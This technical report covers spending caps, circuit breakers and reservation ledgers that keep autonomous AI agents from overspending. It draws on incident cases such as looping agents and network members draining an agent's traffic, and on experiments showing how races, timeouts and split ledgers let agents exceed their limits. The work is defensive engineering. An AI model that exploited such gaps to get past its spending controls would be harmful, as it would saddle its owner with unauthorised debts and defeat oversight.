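# Solvency governors for autonomous systems: spending caps and circuit breakers that stop an agent before it owes more than it can pay

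## What a solvency governor is and what it is meant to prevent

A solvency governor is a control that sits outside an autonomous system and limits its spending. It adds up what the system has spent and promised to pay, and blocks or halts further action before the total exceeds what the system's owner can pay. The term has no settled use in the literature. Engineers who build such controls call them budgets, spend limits or cost governors, and people in finance call them pre-trade risk controls. This report uses "solvency governor" for all of them.

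An autonomous system, or agent, is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. In most recent cases, a large language model picks the next step and calls outside services through their programming interfaces (APIs), many of which charge for every call. The order program that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012 was also an agent, although it contained no language model. Agents matter here because they can create debts that somebody else has to pay.

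### The condition a governor maintains

An obligation is anything the agent has caused its owner to owe, including bills that have arrived, work a supplier has finished but not yet billed, and payments that fall due only if some later event happens. Capacity is the money and committed credit available to meet obligations, minus a safety buffer. Exposure is the loss or payment that could still result from actions already taken or reserved.

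The word "reserved" is there because nobody knows the exact cost of many actions until they are over. The governor therefore works with an estimate, the charge, and enters it in a shared record, the ledger, before the action starts. That entry is a reservation. When the action ends, the ledger replaces the reservation with the true cost and releases whatever is left. Before each new action the governor checks one inequality:

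*O* + *R* + *c* ≤ *C*

*O* is the total of the owner's unpaid obligations whose amounts are final, *R* is the total of all open reservations, *c* is the charge for the next action, and *C* is capacity. The governor allows the action if the inequality holds and refuses it otherwise. If exposure exceeds the authorised limit anyway, the event is called an overdraw.

Suppose the owner has $120 and holds back $20 as a buffer, so the limit is $100. The agent has used $55 of computing that the supplier has not billed, and two calls are still running, each with a $15 reservation, so exposure is $85. The agent proposes a $12 action, and the governor lets it start because 55 + 30 + 12 = 97. The agent then proposes a $5 action, which the governor refuses because it would bring exposure to $102. Then one of the two earlier calls finishes at a true cost of $9. The ledger replaces its $15 reservation with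 a $9 unpaid obligation, and exposure falls to $91. The $5 action now fits within the limit because it would bring exposure to only $96.

A counter that included only the supplier's bills would have stayed at zero throughout. A program can also miscalculate the room left after a payment. If the owner pays a first bill of $40, unpaid obligations fall by $40, but so does the money in the account, so capacity drops to $60 and the room left is still $4. A program that subtracted the $40 from the obligations but left the limit at $100 would show $44 of room and let the agent spend the same money twice. The calculation protects the owner only as long as no action costs more than its charge.

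### Cash, solvency and the size of the cap

People use "insolvent" for two conditions. The first is not having enough cash to pay a bill when it is due. A firm with $10,000 in the bank and a warehouse worth $1 million cannot pay a $50,000 bill due on Friday, even though it owns far more than it owes. The second is owing more than one owns. Someone with $5,000 in the bank, no other property and a $20,000 debt due next year is already insolvent in this sense, even though they can pay all of this month's bills.

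The difference matters when the owner has committed credit. A credit line lets the owner pay on Friday, so it counts toward their capacity to pay. But drawing on it only replaces one debt with another, and an owner who borrows $5,000 for computing that produces nothing they can sell is $5,000 poorer. An agent can therefore stay within a limit based on cash plus credit while its owner comes to owe more than they own. To guard against both conditions, the owner has to start with the smaller of two figures, what they can pay when bills fall due and what they own beyond their existing debts, and subtract the buffer.

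A spending cap, in contrast, is a fixed limit on spending per action, run, period, agent or group of agents. It doesn't depend on how much money the owner has. An owner who sets a $500 monthly cap in January and has only $300 left in March may be unable to pay even if the agent stays within the cap. The cap becomes part of a solvency governor when someone ties it to the owner's ability to pay and lowers it as that ability falls.

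Two cases from 2026 show that a dollar figure means little by itself. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), written by a member of DN42, a hobby network for practising the routing techniques of the internet's backbone, describes an agent that posted a request there on 9 May. Its operator had told it to join and index the network, and the operator's key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, would expire the following week. The agent then set up AWS machines for the job. Other members distrusted the plan, and some began wasting its outbound traffic, which AWS charges for. The conversation also turned to how long it would take to scan one block of 2^120 addresses. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

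The members' role matters for the design of a governor because it shows that strangers can deliberately drive up an agent's spending just by talking to it. Whether $6,531.30 is enough to have "bankrupted" someone depends on their means, and Lan Tian wrote as a fellow member of the network, not as the operator.

Amazon's overrun was about 275 times as large. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that the company spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project with Anthropic's model Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That sum does not threaten Amazon's solvency. A $10,000 cap would have let the entire DN42 bill through, but it would have stopped Amazon's project within about a day, even though the company could easily afford to continue.

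### Caps, circuit breakers and alerts

A spending cap limits the amount an agent can spend. A circuit breaker halts activity when a measured quantity, such as calls per minute, failed steps in a row or a price, crosses a threshold, and keeps it halted until a reset. An alert only notifies someone, without halting any activity.

A case from the accounts department of a large financial firm lets us compare the three. It comes from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report by Google's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered it on the trade site Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) later retold it from Mandiant's report. The firm, which Churchill does not name, had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it read and write access to internal billing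 databases. The agent met a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then looped through attempted corrections without stopping or passing the problem to a person. The loop, which involved no attacker, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

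Those figures come to more than four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each, or over $800 a minute. Churchill argues that an alert would have been useless because the run is over by the time it fires. That is true of a daily cost report but overstated for a prompt message to someone at a desk. Even so, an owner who needed ten minutes to read the message and find the switch would have owed another $8,000. A $500 cap checked before each call would have refused further calls after about 150. A circuit breaker with a threshold of 60 calls a minute would have tripped in about 15 seconds, after about $200 of spending.

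The breaker works better here only because the agent spent quickly. If Amazon's $1.8 million was spent evenly, it went out at about $8 a minute, a hundredth of the rate at the financial firm. A breaker tuned to catch sudden bursts would not have tripped in those five months, but a cap on total spending would eventually have taken effect at any pace. A cap refuses an action that would exceed it and may still allow a cheaper one, while a tripped breaker blocks every action it covers until somebody resets it.

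A circuit breaker is harder to distinguish from a spending cap when spending itself triggers it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of AgentGuard, which raises an error once spending crosses a set threshold. Because this kind of check runs after each call returns, the owner has already paid for the call that crossed the threshold. That hardly matters when calls cost $3.30, but it matters a good deal if a single call can be very expensive.

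None of these controls would have fully protected the firm's live transactions. A governor only tracks money, and an agent with write access can do a lot of damage in 150 calls. Churchill's remedy for that damage is to narrow the agent's authority, so that the agent proposes corrections to the ledger and a person or a second check applies them.

### How common such overruns are

The best evidence that the same failure keeps recurring, and not just in isolated cases, is a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to April 2026. The catalogue, by the independent researcher Khan, covers 21 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents.

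Khan began with projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had agent-related tags and at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity. Khan kept those that had a budget or token-limit setting, or an issue (a public bug report or request) whose title complained about overspending. Model providers bill by the token, which is a fragment of text. Khan searched the issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and retained 110, each with a quotation from the thread and any dollar loss the user had reported. The 110 consist of the 63 overruns, 28 admissions by maintainers that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 mixed cases.

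The losses are mostly modest. In the most severe case, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. Another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These users spent more than they meant to, but sums of that size rarely decide whether someone can pay their debts. The catalogue is evidence for the first half of the danger, that spending grows out of control when nothing stops it, but much weaker evidence about insolvency.

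A second rater, who had not seen Khan's labels, sorted the cases again into four classes: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. The two agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, about 89 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance. With *e* at roughly 0.35, kappa is 0.837, which is high. However, kappa measures agreement only on those four labels, and the count of 63 rests on a separate editorial grouping by Khan. Of the 110 entries, 82 carry one of the two bug labels, but only 63 count as confirmed overruns. The second rating therefore supports the claim that the reports describe real faults more than it supports the exact count.

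Khan also sorted all 110 entries, not just the 63, by what went wrong.

| Failure type | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops: the agent repeats a failing step | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost observability: the true cost is hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| Context amplification: the text sent with each call keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control, or one that does not work | 12 | 6 |
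| Delegation: several sub-agents draw on one budget at once | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings that the framework silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the cost | 6 | 2 |

These types are less reliable than the labels. Khan collected the cases first and then derived the types from them, and when a second person assigned the entries independently, kappa was only 0.44. The raters agreed well on poor cost observability (0.78) and media (0.65), but the other types overlap. For example, an agent that retries a failing step while its context grows could reasonably go in either of two rows. The range of causes is still informative. In one entry, a single call by a component meant to observe the agent used up to 2 million tokens.

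These reports cannot show how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects partly because people had complained about overspending in them, then searched those projects for words that describe overspending, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. The sample also omits closed platforms and incidents that firms did not disclose. As a check, Khan selected 20 more projects by popularity alone, collected 3,461 issues, read 186 of them and found qualifying reports in 12 of the 20 projects. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the first search, but only one person classified the reports, and a project with one complaint may have thousands of satisfied users. Khan does not infer a trend from the yearly counts (18, 25, 52, and 15 in the first months of 2026) because the number of frameworks and users grew over the same years.

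Khan found that maintainers often fixed a fault within days, but found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before some user paid for it. The lack of such cases is less damning than it sounds, because a user whose limit worked has nothing to report, so Khan's method would almost certainly miss them.

The variety of causes supports putting the control outside the agent. A developer can fix a retry loop and leave the growing context in place, but a working spending limit bounds the cost of both. Khan makes this point and tests it in controlled experiments. The team T54 made the same argument about financial agents in Fortune (2026), saying that better models make failures rarer but cannot rule them out, and that one failure is enough for an immediate loss when an agent is connected to a brokerage account. Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research told the magazine that "probability is not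 a guarantee". T54 adds that people who cannot bound their losses will give agents only low-risk tasks. However, a spending limit does not make failures rarer. If an agent loops every day, it will keep hitting its limit, and its owner will stay solvent but get very little work out of it.

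## Reserving money before the agent commits it

A model call can run for seconds or minutes. If the governor only checks the next charge against the limit before the call starts, the ledger shows nothing for that call while it runs, and other actions can claim the same remaining budget. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer that carries out agents' requests, that therefore separates two operations. A preflight check rejects a request that would exceed the limit but sets nothing aside. Before a request starts, a reservation records the most it could use. Agent libOS counts tokens, calls and computing time, not money, but the distinction also applies to dollars.

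### Reserve, confirm, cancel

The governor reserves the charge before the action starts and gives the reservation its own number. When the action finishes, the governor confirms the reservation by replacing the charge with the true cost in a single step. If it removed a $15 charge before entering the $9 cost, another agent could claim the whole $15 in between. If the action never runs, the governor cancels the reservation and the full $15 becomes available again. The reservation number lets the governor ignore a repeated message for a reservation it has already confirmed.

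Designers disagree about whether to release a reservation when a call fails. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) presents a Python library that wraps an agent's model and tool calls and releases the reservation whenever a call raises an error. Khan, whose catalogue of overruns accompanies a Rust budget library, keeps the full charge. Agent libOS releases the reservation only if it can establish that the call never started. Pollard's rule is the risky one for solvency, because a provider may do the work and bill for it even if the reply is lost.

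O'Neil described this cycle for databases in 1986, in *The Escrow Transactional Method*. The paper considers databases in which many programs change the same number, such as the stock of an item in a warehouse. Databases usually protected such a number with a lock, which let the first program change the record and kept all others out until it finished. That is tolerable for a change that takes milliseconds, but not for one that waits for a person to answer. O'Neil's method instead sets aside the quantity a program needs and lets the other programs carry on. The database grants a request only if it can guarantee that the program can later complete or abandon its change at any time and in any order relative to the others. Model calls are slow too, and a governor that locked the ledger for the whole of each call would let only one agent work at a time.

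To keep this guarantee, the database must ignore income that might not arrive. Suppose an account holds $100, two actions have reserved $15 each, and a customer may or may not pay in $50. The final balance could be anywhere from $70 to $150. Under the escrow rule, the database refuses a new request for $80, even though the account might end up with enough, because it would fall short if both actions went ahead and the customer didn't pay. O'Neil called earlier methods by Gawlick and Reuter comparable. The main addition was a journal entry for each reservation, which lets the database recover open reservations after a crash.

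### The admission algorithm

An owner often has several limits to keep at once. An agent may work inside a larger job, or workflow, and several workflows may draw on the same owner's capacity. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, a paper written with Laurent Bindschaedler, gives an algorithm that checks all of these limits together. It covers any loss that an agent cannot fully undo, including final payments and deleted data, and it takes the reservation cycle from O'Neil and later database work. In plain pseudocode:

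```
reserve(action, path):        # path = agent, workflow, owner
    charge = price(action)    # computed outside the agent

    atomically:
        for each ledger in path:
            if reserved + committed + charge > limit:
                refuse and stop
        for each ledger in path:
            reserved = reserved + charge

    return reservation number
```

The comparison applies the same inequality, *O* + *R* + *c* ≤ *C*, once to each ledger. Confirming a reservation moves its amount from "reserved" to "committed" in every ledger on the path, and cancelling it subtracts the amount from "reserved".

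The price comes from outside the agent because an attacker who has taken over the agent could otherwise describe a final transfer as refundable and get a low charge. Mohammadi's runtime works out the type of action from a trusted registry of tools. If the registry doesn't recognise an action, the runtime charges it at the most expensive type that matches. (Pricing an uncertain loss is much harder than pricing a metered call, and matters most for fleets.)

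"Atomically" means that no other agent can read or change these ledgers partway through. The algorithm also checks every ledger before it changes any. Suppose an action costs $12, and the agent has used $5 of its $20, the workflow $40 of its $60 and the owner $91 of $100. The charge fits in the agent's and workflow's ledgers but would bring the owner's to $103, so the algorithm rejects the action and leaves all three ledgers unchanged. A program that reserved the money one ledger at a time would have left $12 reserved in the agent's and workflow's ledgers for an action that never ran.

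This bookkeeping takes little time or memory. Mohammadi timed a reservation followed by a confirmation across three ledgers at a median of 2.6 microseconds, with 240 bytes of memory for each open reservation. When 32 threads competed for the same top-level ledger, the system still completed a few hundred thousand of these cycles a second. These figures are for a ledger held in one machine's memory. A ledger that has to survive a power cut must also write every entry to disk, and one that serves several machines must coordinate them before it can enforce a hard limit. The benchmark includes neither step, and the study did not test cancellations or refunds. A disk write or a network exchange typically takes hundreds of times longer than 2.6 microseconds, but even a few milliseconds hardly matter before a call that lasts several seconds.

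### What happens when agents check before any of them records

Khan's catalogue has 11 entries in which several sub-agents drew on one budget at once, and Khan reproduced the fault in a small experiment. A parent agent started three children simultaneously, and each child made one call to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The cap was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call was estimated to cost 31 units but actually cost 23.

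In the faulty version, the program checked the budget before each call and recorded the spending afterwards. The first child compared 0 + 31 with the budget of 60 and started its call. While it waited for the reply, the recorded total was still 0, so the second and third children passed the same check. Together the three spent 69 units. If the first child had reserved its 31 units, the second would have compared 31 + 31 with 60 and stopped.

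| Version | Cap | Children that ran | Mean spending | Overdraws in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python, reservation under a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust, reservation under a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rust, cap split into three shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, cap split into three shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

Three disciplined versions ran at the cap of 60, and none overdrew, but they allowed different amounts of work. (The locked Rust version spent only 1 unit because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.) Splitting the cap gave each child 20 units, less than the 31 it needed, so none of them could run. The locked versions refused two children, although a second could have run after the first. Once the first call had settled at 23, another charge of 31 would have brought the total to only 54. A governor that made children wait for room would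 have done twice as much work under the same cap.

The 30 trials amount to one demonstration repeated, because Khan set the model's randomness to zero, which made them nearly identical. Khan also chose a cap that three calls would exceed. When Khan varied the cap, the version without a lock overdrew at 50 and 60 units but not at 69 or 100. This is arguably the most worrying result, because the same code would pass every test until somebody lowered the cap or added a fourth child.

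Khan's Rust library protects against a programmer who forgets the lock. It represents a budget as a single-use value, and the compiler rejects any program that uses it twice. The library gives no better protection than a correct lock, and for a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did just as well. None of the 21 frameworks in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

Syed and Silaghi tested reservations harder by running groups of separate processes against PostgreSQL, a widely used database, timed to reach the check together. None of the 122 groups that met the test's conditions (exact charges, and reservations that did not expire before the work finished) exceeded its limit. That puts the true failure rate for such groups below 2.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Three weaker counters each overdrew by 280 units in total. One recorded spending only after the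 call, one used a lock that covered only its own process, and one counted settled spending but not open reservations. Everything ran on one physical machine, so the test provides little evidence about delays and broken connections between machines.

Syed and Silaghi also prove that the ledger's total never exceeds its limit, in whatever order the agents act. An empty ledger is within the limit, and a reservation is added only if the total stays within it. Confirmation replaces a charge with an equal cost, and cancellation only subtracts. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, state the same result for their model of agents' permissions, also provided that reservations are atomic.

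### Two processes, two ledgers

Locks and reservations cannot enforce a shared cap if the agents check different ledgers. Microsoft found this out while building TokenOps, its cost control for agents. In the test setup, a research agent searched the web and passed its findings to a summarising agent. They ran as separate processes under one run number with a cap of $2. Each process kept its own counter in memory, starting at zero, so the two agents could spend $4 in total while passing every check.

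This bug does not depend on timing. The summarising agent started only after the research agent had handed over its findings, yet together they could still spend $4 on a $2 budget. Microsoft fixed it by moving the count into one shared ledger. If the summarising agent's next call could cost more than what remains of the $2, TokenOps can now refuse the call before that agent has spent anything.

The fix does not fully prevent the race that Khan demonstrated. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total before each call and updates the shared ledger just afterwards, which saves a network round trip. This works when agents take turns, but agents that run at the same time can all read the same outdated total. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, but it prevents the race only if the ledger sets the charge aside in the same step as the read.

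### Estimating the most a call can cost

The proof above assumes that a call costs exactly what the governor charged for it. A call that costs less does no harm. Syed and Silaghi show that if some calls cost more, the overdraw cannot exceed the total excess. For example, if one call charged at $2 costs $5 and all the others stay within their charges, the owner can end up at most $3 over the limit. The governor can therefore prevent an overdraw by charging the most that each call could cost.

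For a call to a language model, that maximum has two parts:

charge = input price × most input tokens + output price × output cap

The program sends the output cap with its request, and the provider stops generating text at that limit. The program already has the input text, but it may not be able to reproduce the provider's token count because each provider divides text into tokens differently. Khan's library counts bytes instead, assuming that the text never contains more tokens than bytes. For Anthropic's models it doubles the result, because the provider may add text, such as when it expands the descriptions of the agent's tools. The worst undercount Khan observed was by a factor of 1.88, so doubling leaves a margin of only about 6 per cent above that.

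An agent might send an 8,000-byte prompt with an output cap of 4,000 tokens, at prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An estimate of two tokens per byte gives 16,000 input tokens, which would cost 4.8 cents. The full output would cost another 6 cents, so the charge is 10.8 cents. If the prompt actually contains 2,000 tokens and the reply 800, the true cost is 1.8 cents, a sixth of the charge.

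That ratio is realistic. Khan puts the static method's reservations at 4 to 6 times the true cost. Over 5,190 calls the median ratio was only 2.51, but a minority of calls with much higher ratios raised the mean to 6.20. An adaptive version of the byte count added no delay and lowered the median modestly, to 2.11. However, calls used 47.5 per cent of the money reserved for them under the adaptive version, compared with 25.5 per cent under the static one.

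Exact token counts bring the ratio down to between 1.0 and 1.1, but fetching them adds an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Only the input can be counted before the model writes its reply, so the charge must still assume the full output cap. The ratio can be this close to 1 only if the prompt makes up most of the bill or the reply nearly fills its cap.

Reserving more than a call will cost is more restrictive when many calls run at once, because the unused part of each reservation is released only when the call ends. Suppose the limit is $100, and each call costs $1 but requires a $6 reservation. An agent that makes one call at a time can make 95 calls before the next reservation no longer fits. A fleet that starts all its calls together can start only 16, or 47 if each reservation is $2.11.

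Reserving more than a call usually costs can also leave part of a small budget unused. Khan added the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave one agent 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents. The library refused the other 18 because it had to reserve about a cent for the next call, though a typical call cost less than a fifth of that. If the owner pays the provider in advance, larger reservations may also mean keeping more money in the account. In Khan's example, a business that spends $500 a day on model calls reserves $3,000 a day.

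Returning the unused part makes the ledger depend on the provider's report of what each call used. Khan cites four bug reports from the framework Pydantic AI in which that figure was missing or wrong. In a simulation of 1,000 sessions where the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions overdrew. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, every session overdrew, and average spending was more than twice the cap. An owner who distrusts the reports can leave the full charge in the ledger, which keeps spending within the limit but uses up the limit several times faster.

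### Hidden reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The provider bills for this text but usually doesn't return it in full, and Khan reports that it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. Khan assumes that the output cap covers only the visible answer, which would mean the formula above no longer gives a maximum. Khan therefore excludes reasoning models from the library's guarantee, naming OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1.

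That assumption appears to be wrong for OpenAI's current interface. *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, a thread on the company's developer forum, says that `max_output_tokens` limits the total, "including both reasoning and final output tokens". OpenAI describes it on its help pages as a cap on the number of tokens the model will generate, and lists it for GPT-5 models and most of the o-series.

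In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty explained on behalf of OpenAI that the older setting, `max_tokens`, had meant both the number of tokens the model generated and the number the customer received. These numbers differed for the o1 models, so OpenAI required a new setting for them. A program that still calculates its costs from the text it receives will underestimate them, but a charge based on the full cap remains a true maximum.

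The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. APIYI's *max tokens*, a documentation page from a reseller of model access, states that the cap on Claude 5.x covers thinking and visible text together. For DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemini, which Khan also names, an owner can test whether the cap covers both by setting a low cap, asking a hard question and comparing the billed output with the cap.

A cap that includes reasoning has to be large. APIYI recommends starting at 64,000 tokens for coding and long documents. At $15 per million tokens, that adds 96 cents to the reservation for a single call, compared with 6 cents for a cap of 4,000. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the true cost with Anthropic's extended thinking. A low cap makes reservations smaller, but the model may use up its allowance before it answers. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is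 used*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a call that spent its whole allowance on reasoning and returned an empty reply, even though the program had switched reasoning off.

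## Keeping one limit true across delegated agents, crashes and late payments

The reservation cycle keeps spending within a limit as long as every agent checks the same ledger and reports the outcome of each action. Delegation can break both conditions. An agent that delegates work to sub-agents often gives them part of its budget too, and the sub-agents may run on other machines, crash halfway through a payment or lose contact with the ledger.

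### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount a case in which two of four research agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, because nobody had set a budget or watched the bill. Ye and Tan propose giving every sub-agent a budget of its own, under the rule that an agent may not hand out more than it holds:

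*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

*B* is the parent agent's budget and each *b* is one sub-agent's share. A sub-agent that delegates further must follow the same rule with its own share. The parent can divide the money according to the expected difficulty of each task, or equally if it cannot estimate difficulty, and it holds back 10 to 15 per cent for surprises. Any money a sub-agent has left when it finishes goes into a shared pool.

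Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. Three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a writer, worked in turn on each topic with a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. Their shares never added up to more than the joint budget, but in one run an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The rule permits this because it limits only the shares the parent hands out, not the tokens the sub-agents use. If the other two agents had used the remaining 60,000, the run would have consumed 116,000 tokens without breaking the rule.

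The monitor in that test read each agent's usage after every call, so it could only stop the next call. A governor that first reserves the most a call could cost can block any call that might exceed the limit. It still needs a rule for handling the reservation when no reply comes back.

### How a budget for two payments pays for three

In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example of that decision going wrong. Suppose an owner authorises two $50 payments, and a coordinating agent gives agents A and B $50 each.

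| Event | Left to spend, according to the ledger | Payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| B makes its payment | $50 | 1 |
| A reserves its $50 and sends a payment, but no reply arrives | $0 | 1 |
| After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A has died and takes back the $50 | $50 | 1 |
| The coordinator gives the $50 to B, which makes another payment | $0 | 2 |
| A's payment, which was only slow, goes through | $0 | 3 |

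The owner now owes $150 on a budget of $100. The mistake was to treat the lack of a response as proof that A's payment had failed. The coordinator never handed out more than it held, and the ledger's arithmetic was right at every step. Pollard's rule of releasing a reservation whenever a call raises an error can cause the same overdraw with only one agent.

A longer timeout makes the mistake rarer but cannot rule it out. When the timer runs out, the coordinator cannot distinguish a payment by A that never started from one that went through but whose reply is delayed. Refunding the money is safe in the first case but causes an overdraft in the second.

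Two common safeguards don't help much either. Many payment services let the sender attach a unique number, called an idempotency key, to each request and ignore later requests with the same key. The key would stop A's payment from going through twice, but B's second payment is a new request with its own key. The owner could also try to reverse the third payment, but a reversal can fail or incur a fee, and until it succeeds the owner owes money that nobody authorised.

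### Quarantining an uncertain payment

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep A's $50 charged until there is proof of what happened. Their design sends every payment through a gateway, a component outside the agent that records each request it accepts. Just before a request leaves for the gateway, the ledger moves its reservation into quarantine, where no agent can spend it. The money can leave quarantine in three ways:

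- If the gateway supplies a signed receipt with the true cost, the ledger commits that amount and makes the rest available again.
- If the gateway proves that the payment did not happen and never can, the ledger makes the full amount available again.
- If neither proof arrives, an administrator can forfeit the money, which means that no agent may ever spend it under this budget.

To prove that a payment can never happen, the gateway must first bar the request, so that it refuses any delayed copy that arrives later. It must then confirm that it had not accepted the request before barring it, because an accepted payment may still go through.

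The ledger must also write the quarantine entry to disk before the request leaves. If the machine crashes between these two steps, $50 stays blocked until the gateway confirms that no payment was sent, which is only an inconvenience. If the steps were reversed, a crash could leave a real payment listed as an unsent reservation, and a clean-up program might release the money. Keeping reserved and quarantined amounts separate lets a restarted program return the unsent reservations at once and check only the quarantined payments with the gateway.

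Six amounts then account for the whole budget at all times:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is in transit when one agent has deducted it from its ledger and another has not yet added it to its own. The trace below starts with a $30 budget and includes one of Zhu and Wang's example payments, for which an agent reserves $10.00 and the payee charges $7.30.

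| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner issues $30 | 30.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent sends $20 to a sub-agent | 10.00 | 20.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-agent accepts it | 30.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-agent reserves $10 | 20.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request leaves for the gateway | 20.00 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |
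| Timeout passes without a reply | 20.00 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Receipt arrives for $7.30 | 22.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.30 | 0 |
| Sub-agent reserves and sends another $10 payment | 12.70 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 7.30 | 0 |
| No proof arrives, and the administrator gives up | 12.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.30 | 10.00 |

Every row adds up to $30, even after the timeout. In the last row, the agents can spend only $12.70. Subtracting just the $7.30 of committed spending from $30 would give $22.70, which wrongly includes the forfeited $10. That $10 may well still be in the owner's bank account, since the ledger tracks permission to spend and not the money itself. If a receipt for the second payment turns up later, the ledger records it but keeps the full $10 charged, even if the payment cost less.

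Agents can also count the same money twice when they combine their results. Suppose two agents consult the same specialist, which has $10 left, and both report that $10 to a third agent. If the third agent adds up the reports, it will count $20. Zhu and Wang's ledger therefore merges budgets only if they have no money in common, and it closes the old budgets in the same step that creates the new one.

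### Agents that lose contact with each other

Suppose a network fault separates two agents in a fleet, and both know the fleet has $50 left unassigned. Zhu and Wang prove that no program can let either agent spend the money without asking and also guarantee that the fleet spends it only once.

The proof compares three situations. In the first, only the first agent needs the $50, so it must be free to spend it. In the second, the same applies to the second agent. In the third, both need the $50 during the same fault. Each agent sees exactly what it would see if it were the only one that needed the money, so each spends $50 and the fleet spends $100. This happens even if neither agent crashes and both have perfectly reliable storage, and letting the agents decide at random cannot rule it out.

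The solution is to assign each agent a share of the money before a fault occurs. Each agent can then keep spending during the fault, but must stop when its share runs out, even if others have money left. Total spending cannot exceed the amount the owner issued as long as no transfer takes effect between agents that the fault has separated.

This arrangement can leave money idle. If an owner splits $100 equally among ten agents and only one of them gets any work, that agent can spend $10 while the other $90 sits unused. It cannot pay for even a single $12 action. When a program using Khan's Rust library loses track of a share, that share also goes unspent.

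Zhu and Wang reduce the waste by letting agents transfer unused money while they are in contact. If the connection breaks during a transfer, the money may stay in transit, where neither agent can spend it. They also suggest basing each agent's share on expected demand, keeping small reserves in several places and moving money before a planned disconnection. A bad forecast only leaves money with the wrong agent and does not endanger the limit.

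Many owners won't need to split the budget among their agents. An agent that cannot reach the shared ledger often cannot reach the model provider either, so having its own share to spend would help it little. In that case, a single ledger leaves less money idle, although everything stops when the ledger is down. Splitting makes more sense when agents work in different regions or for long periods without a connection.

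### What the proofs and tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove two main results about the ledger. The first is that the six amounts always add up to the amount issued, even if the system crashes or messages are lost or repeated. This requires that nobody can forge a budget, that the owner issues each budget only once, that the ledger saves each change completely or not at all, and that it never reverses a final decision. An engineer can meet most of these conditions with an ordinary database.

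The second result, which matters more to the owner, is that the true cost of all settled payments, plus the most that the uncertain ones could cost, never exceeds the amount issued. This holds only if the gateway recognises repeated requests, refuses the ones it has barred, reports outcomes truthfully and prevents any payment from costing more than its reservation. The agents must also have no other way to pay. An owner can't arrange all of this alone. If a payment service sends receipts but provides no way to check on a missing one, money may stay in quarantine forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can differ from the bill even when it balances.

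Both results apply to one budget at a time. An owner who accidentally issues two budgets against the same $100 can overspend even though both ledgers are correct. The proofs also assume that the ledger and the gateway may crash but never report false information.

Zhu and Wang wrote the proofs by hand and checked small versions of the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach. With two units of budget and two agents, it explored 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. When they changed the design to refund money after a timeout, it found an unsafe refund within a few steps. However, the model allowed each unit of budget only one location, so it could not have detected a unit in two places at once. A separate model of splitting and merging budgets could detect this, but it had only 21 states.

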